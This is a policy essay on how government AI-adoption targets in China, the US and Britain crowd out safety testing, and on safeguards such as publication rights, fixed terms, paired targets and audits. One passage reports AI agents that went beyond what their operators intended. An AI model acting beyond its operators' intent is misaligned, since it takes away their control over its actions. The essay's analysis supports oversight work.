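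The central government went further with its own staff. State agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Some employees were also barred from using it on personal phones connected to the company's network, while other notices only required prior approval. Staff who had already installed it had to report it for security checks and possible removal.

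### Promoters and evaluators in one state

The security bodies repeated their warnings about OpenClaw in public while districts were promoting it. So did the industry ministry, even though it also promotes AI. But OpenClaw threatened data security, which Xi Jinping treats as part of national security. A body that found an agent unfair to job applicants might not have felt as free to object.

The warnings did not bind the districts. Longgang held its conference the day after the police ministry's alert. A Reuters report carried by the American radio station KFGO said it was unclear whether the restrictions on state offices would affect the local subsidies. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* concludes that the central authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments and had no unified policy at that point.

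The central government was also split between bodies that promoted OpenClaw and those that evaluated it and issued warnings. A state-backed computing platform offered free tokens for OpenClaw on the same day that the industry ministry's database published its advice, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

Another Shenzhen district, Futian, began using an agent based on OpenClaw in its own offices that month. The agent reviews documents from people applying to change a health permit and gives staff an opinion within minutes, a job that used to take up to a day, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). Officials connected it to the government's external network and relied on existing cloud security. China Daily reports the time saved but no error rate. The agent only advises, so staff could catch its mistakes, but they would do so less reliably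 if its opinions were usually right and the queue was long.

The evidence that the AI Plus targets caused any of this is mixed. Longgang presented its draft as part of the AI Plus initiative, but did not cite the national target of over 70 percent uptake by 2027. In KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*, an official in eastern China described a vaguer pressure, saying that officials have to keep bringing up AI or they may "appear to lag behind". Her city was preparing OpenClaw policies even though her province had little AI industry. Districts also wanted start-ups and jobs, and would have had reason to compete for them without a national uptake target.

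The OpenClaw case mainly shows a problem of scope, because Longgang decided what to subsidize without asking whether anyone had tested it. Timing contributed too, because a state research institute planned to start trials of trust standards for agents like OpenClaw only in late March, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. But Longgang's draft was open for comment until 6 April, so the final version may have added conditions. Establishing that the subsidies did harm would require knowing which firms received money, whether they tested their agents and what went wrong afterwards.

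### What followed

In May, China's internet regulator, planning commission and industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines set safety requirements and list 19 uses to encourage, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Users are to keep the final decision, and agents may not exceed the permissions they receive. The guidelines also support mandatory standards for health care and transport. The Chinese business publication Caixin interprets them as a way to advance the 70 percent target, according to a summary in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer, likewise thinks they give public bodies and state firms rules for pilots and testing so that adoption can proceed. If so, the target gave officials a reason to write safety rules,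 as the trust argument predicts, but the rules came only after agents had spread.

By September the craze was over. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes this mainly to the software being hard to use and the cost of tokens, and reports that more copies were now running in the United States than in China. Some beginners had already paid people to remove it. Global Voices reports that many users switched to Chinese versions that seemed safer, so the security bodies' warnings had some effect, but cost probably did more to end the craze.

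### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable language model that anyone could download, and Chinese public bodies rushed to adopt its models. Local governments used them to draft documents and answer the public's questions, and by the spring at least 300 hospitals were using them to help with diagnosis and treatment decisions.

In *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2025) criticised how quickly hospitals were adopting DeepSeek's models. They warned that the models can produce plausible but false answers and that doctors may rely on the models too heavily. Many hospitals ran the models on their own computers, which keeps patients' records on site but makes each hospital responsible for its own security. Large hospitals may have the staff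 for this, but many smaller ones do not.

A hospital can also download a general-purpose model that its developer has never shown to work for a particular diagnosis. A careful evaluation would compare the model's advice with that of experienced doctors on the hospital's own patients, including those with rare diseases or incomplete records. It would then check whether doctors make better decisions with the model than without it, because even an accurate model can do harm if doctors trust it when it is wrong.

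The *JAMA* article supports the concern that hospitals had too little time for evaluation, but its argument is based on how the models behave, not on measured harm to patients. Some of its authors worked at Chinese universities and criticised the rollout openly, so a lack of open criticism was not the problem. The national AI Plus targets cannot have caused the rush, because the State Council published them in August 2025, months after the rush began. Low cost and fear of falling behind are better explanations. Checking the concern would require each hospital's record of what it tested before doctors started using the model.

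Tests can also become outdated when governments replace models quickly. The official in eastern China told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that her government had "frantically pushed" DeepSeek but was mostly using ByteDance's Doubao a year later. If a hospital switches models that quickly, a test of the old model provides little evidence about the new one.

### The American budget office's memo

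On 3 April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It requires large agencies to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI use within 180 days, but sets no target for the share of staff or agencies using AI.

The same memo also sets safety requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had 365 days to comply, until April 2026, and had to stop using systems that did not meet the requirements by then.

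President Biden's budget office had set similar requirements in 2024, with a deadline of 1 December that year. The new memo replaced them and made the deadline for the checks 16 months later. This is evidence for the time channel, but it is weaker than it looks because some agencies had already done the work and the old memo allowed extensions.

The memo also lets each agency's Chief AI Officer waive a check. The officer must find in writing that the check would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The White House described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person responsible for spreading AI can also decide that a test is too much of an obstacle. If an officer has promised to launch a tool for processing disability claims in June and testers need until September, she can argue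 that the delay would leave thousands of people waiting for payments. She might be right, but the waiver would also let her meet her own deadline.

Officers must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary, so waivers are hard to hide. Small pilots are exempt from the checks if the officer certifies them. This is sensible for a trial on a few volunteers, but the checks could be delayed for a long time if a pilot keeps growing.

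GAO audits found 571 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282 over the same period. This growth came before the memo, so the memo cannot have caused it, but it left agencies with far more systems to check.

In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, warned that the department had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of the AI chat tools its clinicians were using. Officials had not coordinated with the department's own patient safety centre on those risks. The department had therefore authorised the tools without a system for learning whether they harmed anyone. The warning does not show that the tools caused harm or that the memo caused the gap. Better evidence of the memo's effect would be how many waivers each agency granted and how many systems agencies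 switched off when the April 2026 deadline passed.

### The Pentagon's deadlines

The Pentagon has set a much tighter timetable. In a January 2026 AI strategy, its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to get the newest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the processes that could block rapid deployment, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

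Hegseth also explicitly justified accepting less assurance, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a model reliably does what its users intend. This is the most direct official statement in any of these cases that speed should come before caution. Delay is also dangerous, since an army that adopts useful technology later than its enemy may lose lives. In the formula for worthwhile evaluation, he claims that B, the benefit lost during each month of delay, is very large. But he applies the same 30 days to every new model, whether soldiers will use it to summarise emails or to plan an attack, although the harm from a failure differs enormously between these uses.

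The evidence here concerns the time allowed for testing and the standard a model must meet. Thirty days may be enough to repeat a set of automatic tests on an updated model, but it is short for trials in which soldiers use the model under realistic conditions. The order does not prove that testing was poor, because officials could start testing before a model's release or restrict a new model to low-risk work. A fair assessment would compare the tests they planned with the tests they carried out, but much of that information is likely to be classified.

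The Pentagon had already cut its independent testers in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the military services run many of the tests it oversees. Hegseth's official reason was that an internal review had found duplicated work and tasks the law did not require. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is over $6 million for each post cut, so most of the saving must come from something other than salaries, such as contractor support.

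The staff cut is the clearest evidence for the staff channel, but it is weak evidence that AI adoption was the cause. The official reason did not mention AI, and the cut came more than seven months before the strategy. Still, the strategy made the cut more serious, because the office had fewer people just as the number of AI systems was likely to rise. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* notes that the Pentagon had also offered $200 million contracts to AI companies including Google and xAI. Evidence is missing on whether the smaller office examined fewer AI systems, or examined them less thoroughly, than it would have with its old staff.

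### Public bodies in Britain

British departments are supposed to publish a record of how they use important algorithmic tools, including what each tool does and how they manage its risks. The government made these records compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 by that January. The committee also called for a balance between "industry support and ethical use", according to *UK Public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights* by Glitch, a British charity. Glitch worries that the government is expanding AI use in public services while AI safety regulation has gaps. It had told the committee that such use needs clear limits, scrutiny by regulators and transparency.

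The low number of published records is evidence that departments disclose little to the public, which makes the other channels harder to observe. It does not prove that departments ran few tests, because a department may have tested a tool carefully and neglected the paperwork. A department may also have filled in a record after only a superficial check.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech, published a broader criticism on 3 September 2026. The full report, *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), examines how the state develops, buys and uses AI, and the group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* summarises the findings. Public spending on AI rose by over 800 percent between 2018 and 2025, and the state now has about 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. Mackenzie-Gray Scott found "minimal indication" that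 officials develop AI with reference to the laws on data protection, equality and human rights. He thinks the government's main motive is economic growth, and he recommends an oversight authority independent of ministers and industry.

His findings fit the worry about scope, since an official who asks only whether a tool saves money may not ask whether it treats people lawfully. But the lack of published evidence does not show that officials ignored the law. Open Rights Group, which commissioned the report, had also already campaigned for tighter rules. Three MPs from different parties wrote forewords, including Labour's Allison Gardner, who argues that clear regulation is vital for public trust. Her party is in government, so the criticism does not come only from ministers' opponents.

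Ministers would answer that rules already exist. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. Under the government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025, officials should test a product fully before deployment, check it regularly afterwards and keep meaningful human control. The guidance is sound, but other evidence is needed to know how often officials follow it.

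Some British checks are public. Officials tested Consult, a government tool that sorts responses to public consultations, by comparing its work with that of human experts on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation. The results were very similar. This is the kind of evidence a department should have before using a tool widely. But sorting comments is one of the easier tasks to evaluate, because people can read the same comments and compare their answers. It is much harder to find out whether a system that flags benefit claims for investigation is wrongly delaying payments to people who give up without complaining.

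How the government works with suppliers may also affect when it evaluates their products. Privacy International reports that officials in the science department call their partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement", because they want to develop and expand a tool instead of buying a finished one. Working closely with a company can let testers find faults early. But a collaboration may lack the obvious moment for testing that an ordinary purchase has, before the department signs the contract or accepts the product, so it can grow from a pilot into a national service without anyone deciding that it is ready.

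Britain has no numerical adoption target, so a target cannot have caused its missing records. The general push for adoption could explain them, but so could a shortage of specialists, old computer systems or weak enforcement of the rule that requires the records. Officials could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the date and results of each tool's first test and the date staff started using it. If tests often came after the launch, or if departments kept launching tools that had failed them, there would be much stronger evidence that departments were adopting AI faster than they could evaluate it.

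## Ways to protect evaluation when a target is in force

If departments published when they tested each AI tool and when staff began using it, outsiders could spot a rushed rollout. But a minister who dislikes what the dates show can decline to publish them. Governments could also put AI promotion and safety evaluation in separate agencies, but new agencies can take years to work well, and politicians can merge them again. Other safeguards can protect evaluators who stay in the same department as the officials promoting AI.

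### A right to publish

An evaluator with a legal right to publish does not need a minister's consent to release bad news, so officials have less reason to press it to stay silent. American inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, come close to having this right. By law they report to Congress twice a year, and the agency's head may add comments but may not rewrite the report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general exposed the delayed shutdown of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The Department of Veterans Affairs' watchdog kept reporting after President Trump dismissed its chief, and a year later it criticised the department's AI chat tools.

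According to *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, revealing DeepSeek's security weaknesses was a public service because it warned companies to take extra precautions. But companies can also block publication. Byrne told Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

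Publishing has two main drawbacks. A detailed account of a fault can help attackers, so an institute could announce the fault at once and hold back the method until the company has had time to fix the fault. Security researchers often allow about 90 days. Companies may also stop sharing models voluntarily, so a duty to publish works best alongside a legal power to demand the models.

### A fixed term and a separate budget

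The head of an evaluation body has less reason to please the minister if they serve a fixed term that the minister cannot end early. The head of GAO, the American audit office, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. GAO criticised the FCC in 2012 and the offshore safety bureau in 2016, while President Obama's appointees ran both. NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. The protection therefore comes mostly from the rule on dismissal. Such a rule may also prevent a government from replacing a poor chief, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI.

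An official with a fixed term can still have ties to a company. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to object to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a state research funder, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked whether some conflicts of interest are too serious to manage through recusal, where the official stays out of particular decisions. Recusal would work badly at a testing institute. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a chief who stayed out of decisions about one of them would miss a large part of the job.

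An evaluator also needs money that the promoter cannot take away. CAISI, the American testing centre, has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A third of that is a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for updating government computer systems. A centre that depends on a short-term loan will struggle to hire people for a three-year study.

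Fees gave the FDA a steadier income that grew with its workload, but also made it dependent on the industry and its deadlines. Britain's National Audit Office avoids both problems because a commission of MPs, not the Treasury, approves its budget. However, money set aside for one purpose is harder to move when needs change.

A government could also tie the testing budget to spending on adoption. Canada's safety institute gets five cents for each dollar in the country's two largest adoption programmes. If a law fixed that ratio, the institute's budget would rise whenever ministers spent more on adoption. Ministers could get around the law by promoting AI through tax breaks, which might not count as spending.

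### Review clocks that stop

A review deadline does less harm if it excludes the time a company takes to supply missing data. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess a new drug, but the clock stops while the company answers the agency's questions. An AI evaluator could start the clock when a supplier delivers the complete system, and restart it if the supplier replaces the underlying model. Late delivery would then postpone the launch instead of shortening the tests.

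The December surge in approvals that Cohen and colleagues found also occurred in Europe, so stopping the clock doesn't remove every pressure to hurry. An evaluator can also abuse the pause by requesting trivial data to hide its own delays. Publishing both the total time and the time on the clock would make that visible. Trump's 2025 order to the NRC allows pauses only when the applicant is at fault, so the agency cannot stop the clock because a question is hard.

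### A separate body to investigate accidents

An accident investigator that never approves products has no earlier decision to defend, unlike the FDA office that approved Vioxx. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, does not certify aircraft, so it can freely criticise the FAA, which does.

However, the board can only advise. The FAA did not require the cargo-hold smoke detectors the board had recommended until after the ValuJet crash. If the regulator had to answer each recommendation publicly, with reasons, such advice would be harder to ignore. The main drawbacks are the expense of a permanent expert staff and the time companies spend answering its questions.

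AI has no equivalent body, and evaluators can also be involved in accidents. Narayan (2026, *Artificial intelligence update*) told Parliament about AI agents that over the summer went beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI and Anthropic reported some of these incidents, and the AI Security Institute reported one of its own. The institute deserves credit for this, but should not be the only judge of what went wrong.

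According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause of a November cyberattack on Britain's welfare department and asked the department to arrange an expert-led review of the lessons. The department knows its own systems best but also has the most to lose from a critical finding.

Investigators cannot examine accidents that nobody reports. The British government's cyber security bill would require operators of essential services, such as energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to government services. In the United States, a House committee has approved a bill for a voluntary programme to track AI flaws, and a new group of lawmakers wants to bring developers, experts and officials together after incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety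 caucus amid rising security concerns*). Neither the programme nor the group would be a standing investigator with a right to evidence.

### Paired targets

The safeguards above protect the evaluator but leave the adoption target unchanged. A paired target counts a new system only if it also meets a measured safety requirement, which changes what the minister gains from adoption.

The United Nations' HIV programme, UNAIDS, set a target of this kind in 2014. By 2020, 90 percent of people with HIV would know they had it, 90 percent of those would be on treatment, and the drugs would suppress the virus in 90 percent of those treated. A country could not meet the whole target with ineffective drugs. The world missed the first two goals but roughly met the third, so the quality of treatment held up as more people received it. Better drugs also helped, so the target's design may deserve only part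 of the credit.

To see how pairing would work for AI, suppose a country has 1,000 high-risk deployments a year and can evaluate 400 of them. It adopts a target of 5,000 deployments without hiring more evaluators. The table shows what happens under different rules and when officials cheat.

| Situation | High-risk deployments | Evaluations | Share evaluated | Number that counts towards the target |
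|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | – |
| Ordinary target | 5,000 | 400 | 8% | 5,000 |
| Paired target | 5,000 | 400 | 8% | 400 |
| Paired target, 3,000 systems relabelled low-risk | 5,000 | 400 | 8% (officially 20%) | 3,400 |
| Paired target, very short evaluations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% on paper | 5,000 |

The paired target counts whichever is smaller, the number of deployments or the number of evaluations. When there are fewer evaluations than deployments, only another evaluation raises the count. In the terms of the earlier model, the government now rewards evaluation directly, so a minister who wants to reach 5,000 has to pay for testers.

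The country would need 12.5 times its present capacity to reach the target honestly. If capacity grew by 40 percent a year, that would take eight years. A government that works this out in advance can choose a realistic date or decide which deployments need a full evaluation.

Pairing still lets the other 4,600 systems run without evaluation, so hospitals and firms don't have to wait for useful tools, but people affected by a faulty system get no direct protection. For the most dangerous uses, a government would need a law that requires evaluation before launch. Pairing also works only if ministers care about the target. If nobody expects to answer for missing it, capping the count at 400 will not persuade anyone to hire testers.

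### Cheating and how to catch it

If low-risk systems count toward the target without evaluation, officials can raise the total by relabelling high-risk systems as low-risk. In the table, they relabel 3,000 systems this way, and the official share of high-risk systems evaluated becomes 400 out of 2,000, or 20 percent.

An auditor could catch this by reclassifying a random sample. Suppose the country also has 17,000 systems that really are low-risk, so 3,000 of the 20,000 low-risk labels are wrong. A sample of 20 would contain at least one mislabelled system 96 percent of the time. A sample of 200 would contain about 30, enough to estimate that 15 percent of the labels are wrong, give or take five percentage points. The auditor could then subtract 3,000 from the count, which would remove the reward for relabelling.

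Officials could also make evaluations less thorough. If a proper evaluation takes ten working days, 400 of them take 4,000 days. Spreading those days over 5,000 systems leaves less than a day for each, yet every system would count toward the target.

Short checks of many systems can find more faults than proper evaluations of a few. Suppose one system in ten has a serious fault and a proper evaluation finds 80 percent of such faults. Evaluating 400 systems properly would then find 32 faults. Short checks of all 5,000 would find more if they caught over 6.4 percent of the faults, so an auditor should not judge evaluations only by the hours spent on them.

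Auditors should have different testers re-examine a random sample of systems that passed. If the original evaluations were short checks that caught only 5 percent of faults, a proper retest of 100 of these systems would find about eight serious faults, compared with about two if the evaluations had been thorough. Auditors could also submit systems with planted faults, much as undercover inspectors carry fake weapons through airport security.

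These audits would need staff who do not report to the minister responsible for the target, or they could leave the same "audit hole" as the English hospital ratings did. A draft US law would require GAO to assess the federal government's progress in adopting AI, according to FedScoop. Congress could ask GAO to retest a sample of the adopted systems in the same review.

### Putting testing institutes into law

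Most of these protections need legislation, and neither the British institute nor CAISI was created by statute. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was therefore able to rename the American body and change its mission in 2025 without a vote in Congress.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put CAISI into law. In February 2026, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill that would authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a broader bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year. Their draft would also override many state AI laws, which all but ended its chances in the current Congress, according to Transformer.

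The U.S. House science committee unanimously approved a narrower bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 25 June. It would give CAISI a legal basis but few of the protections an evaluator needs.

- The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term.
- The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and could not make public any information from a developer without the developer's consent.
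- The centre could receive up to $20 million a year, but Congress would still decide the actual amount. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.
- The centre would have no regulatory power, and the law creating it would expire after five years.

The bill would also make the centre responsible for continued American leadership in AI, which would write a dual mandate into law. But the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, so a Commerce Secretary could not easily keep a warning from the White House. The confidentiality rule may also lead companies to share more, because regulators could not use the information against them. A software industry association supports giving CAISI a legal basis and more resources,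 and companies have little reason to oppose a centre that cannot regulate them.

Britain has moved away from setting up its AI Security Institute in law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports that a planned bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day, and make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Feryal Clark still promised a law on the most powerful AI systems.

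By July the emphasis had changed. Asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, first called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", then argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. This makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical scanner, because the risk depends on the use. It works less well for dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with biological weapons, which no single industry's regulator covers.

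In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asks for an AI bill and a new regulator, because no single body coordinates the existing regulators. The committee says the government has focused on the growth benefits of AI, though it has also reduced some risks, especially to national security. In September 2026 ministers declined to back a ban on superintelligence but were considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

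If the AI Security Institute became an arm's-length body, it would lose some of its closeness to the prime minister. But ministers have mostly objected to making it a regulator, which a statute need not do. The National Audit Office cannot stop a department from doing anything, yet its chief has a fixed term, its budget comes through Parliament and it can publish criticism of ministers. A short act could give the institute the same protections and leave its role advisory. Guaranteed access to new models would need a separate legal power, and companies and the American government are most likely to resist that part.
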